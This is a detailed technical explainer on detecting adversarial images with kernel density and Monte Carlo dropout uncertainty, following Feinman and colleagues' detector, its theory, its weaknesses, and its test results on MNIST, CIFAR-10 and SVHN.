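Two earlier papers supported the expectation. *Deep Manifold Traversal* (2015) moved images from one class to another by changing their deep features instead of their pixels. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) blended the representations of neighbouring images, and the blends looked more plausible when they came from deeper layers. Its examples came from autoencoders and Boltzmann machines, which learn to model the images. Features from a classifier may not be as well organised, because it learns only to tell classes apart.

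An attack would also change pixel distances only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the BIM-A attack had an average distortion of 0.48, and a change of that length alters the distance to any training image by at most 0.48. But to change the label, the attack must move the image's feature vector in the final hidden layer across a class boundary.

Feinman and colleagues' code, mirrored on uithub as *detecting adversarial samples*, estimates density from the layer before the logits. This layer has 128 values for MNIST and SVHN and 512 for CIFAR-10, compared with ten logits for each dataset. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, instead places the calculation in the logits.

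The density is computed from training examples of the predicted class alone because an adversarial input may still resemble its true class. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8. The altered image's features may lie fairly close to those of ordinary 3s, so its density could be high if computed over all the training data but low if computed over only the 8s. This method can also produce false alarms, because an unaltered 3 that the classifier misclassifies as an 8 may also lie far from the training 8s.

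### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate consists of separate spikes over the training points. A clean input that falls between the spikes gets a low score, and the detector raises a false alarm. If the bandwidth is too large, the bumps merge and fill the gaps where the detector is supposed to find adversarial inputs. Feinman and colleagues illustrated both errors with two clusters of points on a line.

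The bandwidth can also change which of two inputs looks more suspicious. Suppose input A lies at distances 1, 5 and 5 from the stored vectors, and input B lies at distance 2 from all three. With a bandwidth of 1, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.02, so B looks more suspicious. Raising the bandwidth to 5 changes the scores to 0.57 for A and 0.85 for B, which makes A look more suspicious.

When the bandwidth is very small, the ranking depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest stored vector. When it is very large, each kernel value is close to $1 - \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2$, so the ranking depends on the average squared distance to the stored vectors, which equals the squared distance to the class's mean feature vector plus a constant for the class. Bandwidths between these extremes give a test between a nearest-neighbour test and one based on distance from the class mean.

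Feinman and colleagues recommend the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable under the estimate. The test needs different points from those that carry the bumps. Otherwise the best bandwidth would be zero, because ever narrower and taller bumps make the points beneath them ever more probable. The code uses values found by cross-validation, which builds the estimate from part of the data and tests it on the rest:

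| Dataset | Numbers in the feature vector | Bandwidth in the code | Equivalent $\sigma$ in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| SVHN | 128 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The last two columns differ because the code uses scikit-learn. According to that library's *Density Estimation*, its Gaussian kernel divides the squared distance by $2h^2$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. The equivalent bandwidth in the formula is $\sqrt{2}$ times the one in the code.

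A bandwidth is meaningful only relative to the scale of a network's features, and the code includes a warning to tune it again if the network changes. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with a penalty on large weights in its last two hidden layers, which probably shrank all the feature vectors and the distances between them. Its small bandwidth therefore does not show that the CIFAR-10 classes are more compact.

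All ten classes of a dataset share the same bandwidth. A class whose images vary a lot will have more widely scattered features and lower densities, so a single threshold will probably flag its clean images more often. The tuning uses no adversarial inputs and finds the bandwidth that best describes clean data, which may not be the one that best separates clean inputs from attacks.

### Storage and computing time

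Storing 512 numbers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. For every new input, the detector computes 5,000 distances, one for each training image of the predicted class. That is a tenth of what comparing the input with all ten classes would require, but the owner still has to store the vectors for every class.

Storage grows with the training set. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), a density method that stored a vector of 768 numbers for each training image, along with other statistics, needed 8 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis distance, a common alternative, requires only an average feature vector for each class and one matrix that describes how features vary around those averages, so its memory use does not depend on the number of training images.

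Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *FADER* that several detectors, including the kernel density detector, store too many points. They replaced the stored training points with a fixed number of learned points, each with its own weight and bandwidth, all trained together. This required up to 73 times fewer points on MNIST and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10 than the detectors they tested, without lowering accuracy on clean or adversarial inputs.

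A random sample of the training points can also be enough for some purposes. When Carlini and Wagner needed to compute the score repeatedly during an attack on MNIST, they began with 100 training points, less than 5% of the total.

### Why many dimensions weaken the estimate

A density estimate depends on nearby training points, which become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. By the error formula in Chen's tutorial, halving the typical error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension and about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times as much in 128, the number of dimensions for the MNIST detector. Feinman and colleagues note that a larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth, but by Chen's formula, doubling the data narrows the best bandwidth by 13% in one dimension and by only 0.5% in 128.

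Distances between points also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Two points drawn at random from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution are 1.1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In 512 dimensions, they are about 32 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, which makes it harder to distinguish dense regions from sparse ones.

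Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, studied how the sum of kernels behaves when both the number of points $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ are large. The behavior depends on the bandwidth and on the ratio $(\log n)/d$. At large bandwidths, many points contribute and the estimate is stable. Below a critical bandwidth, a few of the nearest points contribute almost the whole sum, so the estimate depends heavily on which points are in the dataset.

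Biroli and Mézard's realistic example has 10,000 images in 500 dimensions, so the ratio of the natural log of the number of points to the dimension is 0.018. The CIFAR-10 detector compares an input with 5,000 points in 512 dimensions, a ratio of 0.017. In the cases Biroli and Mézard analysed, the best bandwidth was below the critical value. The best bandwidth was the one that minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability of new data, which is what Feinman and colleagues aim to do when they tune the bandwidth. If the same result holds for network features, the density score is close to a nearest-neighbour distance in practice. Carlini and Wagner similarly describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's features.

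Real features are probably easier to handle than these calculations suggest, because they don't fill all the available dimensions. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) derives a bound for data concentrated on a lower-dimensional set. Relative to the density near that set, the random error depends on the set's dimension, not the number of coordinates. If the features of one class varied in only 10 dimensions, halving the error would take roughly 128 times as much data. The detector can also work with inaccurate densities, as long as adversarial inputs score lower than clean ones.

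That ordering can fail too. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested several scores on a related task, recognising images of kinds that a classifier was not trained on. A nearest-neighbour distance had an average ROC-AUC of 81.5% on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, but 44.8%, which is worse than guessing, on a vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained on ImageNet. A version of the Mahalanobis distance reached 84.1% on the transformer's features, so they still contained useful information. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to "hubs", a few training points that become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs and so make unfamiliar images seem close to the training data.

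### The density score during an attack

Feinman and colleagues also attacked a few MNIST images with the basic iterative method and, after each step, computed the image's density under its true class and under the class the network finally assigned. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step at which the predicted label changed.

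They took this as support for their expectation that an adversarial input moves towards the wrong class's data without reaching it. But the plots don't show that the input has to stop before it gets there. The detector compares an input only with its predicted class, so its score follows the falling curve until the label changes and the rising curve afterwards. The score is therefore lowest around the change of label. BIM-A stops at that point, which leaves the input where the detector is most likely to flag it, but an attack that continues could move the input into a dense region of the wrong class, where the score is high.

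Continuing the attack does not always have that effect. Feinman and colleagues measured the share of adversarial inputs that had a lower density than the clean images they came from. On MNIST, the share fell from 98.0% for BIM-A to 90.5% for the longer BIM-B. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 76.4% to 98.8%. BIM-B may have pushed the CIFAR-10 features past the wrong class's training data, since the attack increases the classifier's loss, which has no term for keeping features near training points.

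How far the features move also depends on the type of attack. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) counted how many of an adversarial input's nearest training points at each layer belonged to the correct class and how many to the wrong one. In the first layers, most belonged to the correct class. In the later layers of a CIFAR-10 network, almost all belonged to the wrong class if the attack limited the largest change to any pixel, as the basic iterative method does. Inputs from attacks that limit the $L_2$ distance often still had more neighbours from the correct class near the final hidden layer. These counts do not measure density, since an input can be far from all of its nearest neighbours.

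An attacker can also aim for a dense region directly. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) took pairs of images and adjusted one until its final-layer features nearly matched those of the other. This was easy to do, and the two images still had completely different content. If the second image is a training image of the wrong class in a dense region, the adjusted image will also have a high density score. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector, they measured how much distortion this takes.

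Detectors based on feature distance can still fail when the attacker takes them into account. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse of the usual problem: images that are changed greatly but that the classifier still gives their original label. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker added the feature distance to the loss, both this detector and a second one fitted to different data caught none.

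## Uncertainty from dropout

Feinman and colleagues added an uncertainty score to kernel density. The score relies on dropout, a common training method, and on a theory that treats a network trained with dropout as an approximate Bayesian model.

### Dropout in training

Dropout takes little computation and reduces overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data but poorly on new data. For each training input, the algorithm picks random units and sets their activations to zero. It computes the loss and its gradient with those units off, then picks a new random set for the next input. This makes units less likely to depend too closely on one another.

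Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Each choice of units to switch off therefore defines a smaller, "thinned" network, and all the thinned networks share one set of weights. A layer of 128 units has $2^{128}$ thinned versions.

Dropout is normally turned off after training. The network then uses every unit, with its weights scaled so that each layer receives about the same total input as in training, and the same image always produces the same output. Monte Carlo dropout instead leaves dropout on, runs the image through the network many times and uses the variation in the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

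### What a Gaussian process adds to density

The theory behind the score starts from the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A covariance function specifies how similar a function's values at two inputs are likely to be. Training data make functions that fit them badly improbable. The prediction at a new input is the average of the remaining functions' values there, and the uncertainty is the variance of those values.

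Suppose that a Gaussian process takes numbers as inputs, the covariance of its values at $x$ and $y$ is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, and each measurement has a noise variance of 0.01. There is one training point at 0, one at 2, and two at 20. The test inputs are 1 and 21. Each has two training points at a distance of 1, and the others are too far away to matter, so a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 1 gives both the same score. But the Gaussian process has a variance of 0.36 at 1 and 0.63 at 21, because the measurements at 0 and 2 constrain the function at 1 from both sides, whereas the second measurement at 20 adds little to the first.

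Feinman and colleagues used a similar picture to justify adding an uncertainty score to density. In their one-dimensional example, two test points are equally far from their nearest training points but have very different uncertainties.

The variance in this kind of regression depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels, so it does not rise just because a class boundary is near. In a classifier, the softmax function makes the predicted probabilities vary more near a boundary. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If dropout moves this difference by 1 in either direction, a difference of 0 gives probabilities from 27% to 73%, but a difference of 5 gives probabilities from 98.2% to 99.8%.

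### From dropout to a Gaussian process

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes that each take the previous one's output as input. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random hidden units, and approximate it with a finite number of units. The Gaussian process becomes a neural network with random weights.
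2. Give the weights a bell-shaped prior distribution. Combining the prior with the training data gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights in light of the data, which is too difficult to compute.
3. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$. Under $q$, the weights leading out of each unit have their learned values with probability $p$ and are all zero otherwise. Drawing a network from $q$ is the same as applying dropout.
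4. Adjust the learned values to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The last step amounts to minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $\omega$ stands for all the weights, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The first term measures how badly the thinned networks fit the labels. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random thinned network per training input, which gives the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term penalises distance from the prior and becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared weights. This penalty, called weight decay, is also common in ordinary training. A network trained with dropout and weight decay therefore needs no further training to provide uncertainty estimates.

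In one experiment, networks learned from about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and then predicted values far beyond the data. With dropout off, a five-layer network predicted an implausible value for a distant point, with no sign that it was unreliable. With dropout on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the outputs varied widely between runs.

Because the equivalence is between two training objectives, training optimises $q$ to match the true posterior as well as its restricted form allows, but the match isn't guaranteed to be close. Gal (2016) warns in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the resulting uncertainty is not calibrated, so its size can differ from one dataset to another. The method also tends to underestimate uncertainty, because the divergence penalises $q$ heavily for including weights that the posterior rules out and less for omitting weights that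 it allows. Uncertainty far from the data also depends on the network's design. In the carbon dioxide experiment, it kept growing with distance in a ReLU network but stayed bounded in a network with tanh units, whose activations cannot exceed 1.

The theory requires dropout before every layer of weights, but Feinman and colleagues' networks had it only near the end. They write that they used no weight decay, although their code penalises large weights in two layers of the CIFAR-10 network. In the classification version of the derivation, zero weight decay corresponds to an infinitely wide prior, which is not a proper probability distribution.

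### Computing the score

The detector computes the score as follows:

1. Run the input through the network $T$ times with dropout on, choosing new random units each time, and record the vectors of class probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$.
2. Average the squared lengths of these vectors.
3. Average the vectors themselves and take the squared length of the result.
4. Subtract the value in step 3 from the value in step 2, and flag the input if the difference exceeds a threshold.

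Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes, and Carlini and Wagner used 30. In symbols, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\right\|^2.$$

A squared length is a sum of squares over the classes, so the score separates into one term per class:

$$U(x) = \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_{t,c}^2 - \bar y_c^2\right) = \sum_c \mathrm{Var}(\hat y_c),$$

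where $\hat y_{t,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$ and $\bar y_c$ is its average over the passes. The score is therefore the sum of the variances of the class probabilities.

Here is an example with two classes and four passes:

| Pass | Probability of class A | Probability of class B | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
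| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The average vector (0.7, 0.3) has a squared length of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the score is 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. Computing the variances directly gives 0.085 for each class, which also adds up to 0.17. Most of the score comes from the fourth pass, the only one that favors class B.

Feinman and colleagues average the variances over the classes instead of summing them, which would give 0.085 here. This divides every score by the number of classes and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The summed score is highest when each pass is completely confident and the passes are split evenly among all the classes, with a maximum of 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

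### Errors on which all passes agree

If all four passes had given (0.9, 0.1), the score would have been 0, even if the correct label was B. The score measures only disagreement among the passes, so it cannot reveal an input on which every thinned network makes the same mistake.

The score also misses uncertainty that is the same in every pass. Gal considers three sets of outputs from a cat-and-dog classifier. In the first, every pass gives (1, 0), and in the second, every pass gives (0.5, 0.5). The variance score is 0 for both, although the second set gives cat and dog equal probability. In the third, half the passes give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), and the score is 0.5. Other measures, such as entropy, treat the (0.5, 0.5) outputs as uncertain.

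The final hidden layer offers a simple view of when passes agree. Suppose there are two classes and dropout applies only to this layer. Let $c_i$ be the amount that unit $i$ adds to the difference between the logits. If the network divides the remaining activations by $p$ to make up for the missing units, the difference has a mean of $\sum_i c_i$ over the passes and a variance of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

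At a dropout rate of 0.5, the fraction equals 1. Suppose two inputs both have a mean difference of 5. For the first, 100 units each contribute 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the predicted label almost never changes. For the second, 30 units each contribute 0.5 and 20 units each contribute −0.5, so the standard deviation is 3.5 and about 6% of passes give the opposite label. With dropout off, the classifier would assign both inputs the same probabilities.

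The score is therefore high when units support different labels or when the label depends on a few units, and low when many units support the same label. An attack that stops just past the class boundary may leave units supporting different labels, but one that continues may make more of them support the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With BIM-A, which stops when the label changes, 83.4% of the adversarial inputs had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, compared with only 4.0% for the longer BIM-B. An attacker who knows about the detector can directly try to make many units support the wrong class.

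The predictions of thinned networks are also far from independent. The same adversarial input often misleads separately trained networks, and thinned networks are even more alike because they share weights.

Dropout samples can agree on a wrong answer even without an attack. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used a generative model to produce images across a two-dimensional map of MNIST. A dropout network confidently classified nonsense images from some regions far from the training data. They suggest that dropout explores only weights close to one good solution and misses other solutions that might disagree.

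### The dropout rate

At a dropout rate of 0, every pass uses the whole network, so the score is always 0. For fixed weights, the variance formula gives nine times as much variance in the logits at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.1. But a higher rate also increases disagreement on clean images, so it does not necessarily separate them better from adversarial ones.

Training can compensate for differences in the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks on the carbon dioxide data with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The network with the lower rate had less uncertainty at first, but the two networks' uncertainties were almost indistinguishable by the end of training. Feinman and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 throughout.

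Other methods learn the dropout rate from data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, describes learning a separate rate for each layer. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) predicts rates from a small set of examples. Its objective can push the rates to zero early in training, which would make all the forward passes identical, so the method keeps the rates between 0.01 and 0.99.

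### The layers with dropout

Feinman and colleagues applied dropout after the last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the image-processing layers, and after the fully connected hidden layers that follow. The layers before the first dropout compute the same result on every pass. Gal describes this as a fixed transformation of the data followed by a Bayesian network. If an attack makes the output of the fixed layers resemble another class, every pass starts from the same misleading features.

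Gal's alternative also applies dropout after every convolution layer, so the early layers contribute to the variation between passes. With that design, the network predicts poorly under the usual practice of turning dropout off and scaling the weights, and even getting a good label requires averaging several passes.

Restricting dropout to the last layers reduces the computation needed for the score, because the detector can run the early layers once, store their output and repeat only the later layers.

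### The number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. A detector may need more if disagreement is rare. Suppose 2% of thinned networks confidently assign a different label to an input and the rest all agree. The chance of sampling none of that 2% is 82% with 10 passes, 55% with 30 and 36% with 50. The summed score is 0 if no pass disagrees and about 0.04 if one of 50 does, so the detector can flag the input on one run and not on another.

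With few passes, the score is also too low on average, by 10% with 10 passes and 2% with 50. This does not affect the ranking of inputs if every input gets the same number of passes, but a threshold chosen with 50 passes would be slightly too high for scores from 10 passes.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of passes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* estimates that predictions with sampling take 20 to 100 times as much computation. Gal points out that a graphics processor can handle copies of the same input as one batch, so the passes together need not take longer than a single one. This saves time but not computation, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may be unable to run the passes together. The spread can also be calculated without sampling, but this requires further approximations.

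### Objections to calling dropout Bayesian

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the quantity dropout was supposed to minimise in training does not exist. Dropout places all its probability on separate points, the weights of the thinned networks, whereas a bell-shaped prior gives any single point a probability of zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined.

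Gal and Ghahramani anticipated part of this problem. Their derivation replaces each point with a very narrow bell curve, and they note that the divergence tends to infinity as the width shrinks to zero. Gal later proposed restricting both distributions to a finite grid of values instead. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same well-defined objective after subtracting a constant that grows without limit. Its gradients match those of the objective that Gal and Ghahramani used, so training does not have to change. But the new objective is not a true measure of distance between distributions, and Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

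*Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) offers another fix, a different form of dropout with a layered prior for which the required condition holds. An earlier paper by Hron and colleagues, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), covers a version of dropout that multiplies activations by random noise and uses a different prior, so it does not apply to the detector.

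In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues called MC dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a curve with ten weights, a case simple enough that they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout could produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the curve, none of them the true one, so it assigned the true curve zero probability. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

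The infinite divergence is not a serious problem for a detector, because any finite collection of networks would have it and their predictions could still disagree on inputs where that helps detection. Le Folgoc and colleagues' more important objection is that every thinned network is a copy of the same weights with some set to zero, so the pattern of variation comes from the design of dropout and not from what the data leave uncertain. The user also sets the dropout rate, often to improve accuracy.

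Gal had already noted that fixed randomness in the weights does not imply fixed uncertainty in the predictions, because later layers can increase the variation for some inputs and reduce it for others. This shows that a network could represent uncertainty well, but not that training makes it do so. Feinman and colleagues' networks also had few layers after the first dropout in which to reshape the variation.

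A further objection is that dropout does not respond properly to the amount of data. If a coin lands heads in 5 of 10 flips, a Bayesian who began with no preference has a standard deviation of 0.14 for the probability of heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, it falls to 0.016. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, duplicating the dataset leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. They call the result somewhat contrived, and Gal and Ghahramani's formula does reduce the weight decay as the dataset grows, but dropout still switches off units at the same rate however much data there is. Learning the dropout rate from the data addresses this, though Osband and colleagues note that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian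 inference.

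## The combined detector and its 2017 test results

Feinman and colleagues designed the density and dropout scores to detect different kinds of adversarial input, so they combined them in one detector. They tested it on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Networks and attacks

Feinman and colleagues trained one convolutional network for each dataset. The MNIST network had two convolution layers and one fully connected hidden layer, and the SVHN network had a second hidden layer. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolution layers and two hidden layers. The researchers attacked only test images that the network labelled correctly, since an attacker has no reason to alter an image the network already gets wrong.

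They used four attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method in its two versions (BIM-A and BIM-B), JSMA and the $L_0$ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The average distortions were:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.22 | 2.62 | 5.37 | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 0.48 | 2.14 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| SVHN | 7.08 | 0.83 | 6.56 | 2.96 | 2.37 |

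After FGSM, the networks still labelled 3% to 7% of the images correctly. After the other attacks, they labelled less than 3% correctly.

Most of these changes are larger than an attacker needs. Carlini and Wagner later attacked unprotected networks using the $L_2$ version of their attack, with an average distortion of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The $L_0$ version makes fewer but larger changes, so the total distortion is greater.

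### Noisy inputs as a control

Feinman and colleagues also made a noisy image for every adversarial one, with a random change of similar size. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, they added Gaussian noise to every pixel. For JSMA and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which change fewer pixels by larger amounts, they picked the same number of pixels at random and set them to an extreme value. The detector had to classify both noisy and clean images as non-adversarial, and the test set held equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images.

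Without the noisy images, a detector that reacted to any change in the pixels would have scored perfectly. It would be of little use in practice because cameras and image compression also add noise.

On MNIST, only 35.6% of the BIM-B adversarial images had higher dropout uncertainty than the matching noisy images used as a control, so a detector that relied on uncertainty would have flagged the harmless noise more readily than the attack. Without the control, uncertainty would have seemed to be a weak sign of the attack, because 60.7% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than the clean images they came from.

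Noise sometimes caused the classifier to make mistakes. Its accuracy on noisy images was 97.2% on MNIST and 79.2% on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Accuracy on clean SVHN images was 92.2%, so noise must have caused the network to mislabel at least 14% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. Flagging one of these noisy images counted as a false alarm, even though an operator might find the warning useful.

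### Joining the two scores

The two scores have very different ranges. Log densities can run into the hundreds, while the average variance of ten class probabilities cannot exceed 0.09. Feinman and colleagues therefore standardised each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then turned the pair into a probability that the input is adversarial:

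$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(w_0 + w_d\,d + w_u\,u)\big)},$$

where $d$ is the standardised negative log density and $u$ is the standardised uncertainty. Training chooses the three weights that make the correct answers in a labelled set of inputs most probable.

Suppose that training gives $w_0 = -1$, $w_d = 1.5$ and $w_u = 1$. Four inputs then come out as follows:

| Input | $d$ | $u$ | Probability of being adversarial |
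|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10% |
| Far from the training data, dropout passes agree | 2 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Fairly near the training data, dropout passes disagree | 0.3 | 2 | 81% |
| Average density, dropout passes agree | 0 | −0.5 | 18% |

At a 50% threshold, the detector flags the second and third inputs, each of which has only one unusual score. It does not flag the fourth, so an attacker who can craft an input with ordinary density and stable predictions will evade detection.

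The regression applies the same weights to every input, so it cannot treat high uncertainty as a sign of one attack and low uncertainty as a sign of another.

### Results by attack

The combined detector had these ROC-AUC values:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
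| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The overall figures pool results from all the attacks, so they depend on the mix. A real attacker can choose the attack the detector handles worst, which would lower the figures to 82.1% on MNIST, 72.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on SVHN.

The lowest value, 72.2%, is for FGSM on CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because FGSM is the simplest of the attacks and other detectors usually catch it easily. Feinman and colleagues also compared each adversarial image with its clean original, and these comparisons show that neither score worked well there:

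| Attack | MNIST: higher uncertainty | MNIST: lower density | CIFAR-10: higher uncertainty | CIFAR-10: lower density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

A possible reason is that FGSM takes one step of fixed size, regardless of how far the image is from the class boundary. Some images may end up just past the boundary and others well beyond it, so their scores would not follow a single pattern.

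Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of the adversarial images produced by the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 had lower density than their originals. But when Carlini and Wagner tested the $L_2$ version of the attack, using a different network and much smaller changes to the images, 80% had higher density than their originals.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, repeated the experiment with code based on the original and similar networks. They trained a separate regression for each attack and also reported each score on its own. These are their ROC-AUC values on CIFAR-10:

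| Score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 64.9% | 68.4% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Dropout uncertainty | 70.5% | 81.6% | 97.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| Both | 70.4% | 81.3% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.8% |

The values for both scores together are close to the original ones, so the weakness against FGSM was not specific to one network. Across all three datasets and five kinds of input, combining the scores improved on the better of the two by at most 4.3 percentage points. The combination was useful mainly because the better score changed from case to case. On MNIST, for instance, density did better than uncertainty against FGSM (78.1% vs. 32.4%) but worse against JSMA (68.8% vs. 88.7%).

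### Uncertainty beyond the class boundary

In the code mirrored on uithub, BIM-B takes 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, each step changes a pixel by up to 0.005, and the total change to any pixel cannot exceed 0.05. One step adds a distortion of at most 0.28, so BIM-A, which stops when the label changes, takes roughly two steps to reach its average of 0.48. Most of BIM-B's 50 steps therefore make an already successful attack more extreme.

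Those extra steps reversed the dropout score on CIFAR-10, where the classifier's predictions were more uncertain for only 4.0% of the BIM-B images than for their originals. Ma and colleagues suggest that BIM-B pushes an image so far past the boundary that switching off half of the units no longer changes the prediction much.

BIM-B only keeps increasing the classifier's loss, which has the side effect of making the classifier highly confident in the wrong class. Because the attack isn't designed to evade detectors, an attacker could defeat a detector that uses only dropout uncertainty without knowing it existed, by letting a standard attack run longer.

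Density fell for 98.8% of the BIM-B images and made up for the failure of uncertainty on CIFAR-10, where the combined detector had its best result against BIM-B. Uncertainty was the more reliable score against BIM-A. Each score thus compensated for the other's weakness, much as Feinman and colleagues had hoped.

The combined detector did less well against BIM-B on MNIST, where the attack's extra steps weakened both scores and made it the hardest attack to detect.

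### Whether the method is independent of the attack

The two scores need only clean training data, but Feinman and colleagues trained the combined detector's regression on adversarial images from the same four attacks they used in the test. The abstract's description of the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm" is therefore true only of the scores. Feinman and colleagues had criticised Metzen and colleagues' detector for needing such training, on the grounds that nobody knew how well the chosen attacks represented all possible ones. Their regression learns only three weights, so it depends on the attacks far less than a neural network would, but a weight can still have the wrong sign for a new attack.

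Ma and colleagues trained a regression on the dropout score alone, using BIM-B images from CIFAR-10, and it detected BIM-B with an ROC-AUC of 97.3%. When they trained it on FGSM images instead, its ROC-AUC on BIM-B fell to 2.7%. A regression on one score learns only whether high or low values are suspicious, and getting this wrong turns an ROC-AUC of $A$ into $100\% - A$. The two results add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the regression had learned from FGSM that high uncertainty is suspicious and was then tested on an attack that lowers it. The FGSM-trained regression did nearly as well against BIM-A, JSMA and the Carlini and Wagner attack as regressions trained on those attacks.

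Adding density does not always prevent the reversal. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) tested a detector that combined the density score with the classifier's highest class probability instead of dropout uncertainty. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC against the basic iterative method was 96.8% when the detector was trained on that attack and 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM. On a ResNet, it fell from 82.3% to 16.2%. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance stayed at about 99% on both networks when trained on FGSM.

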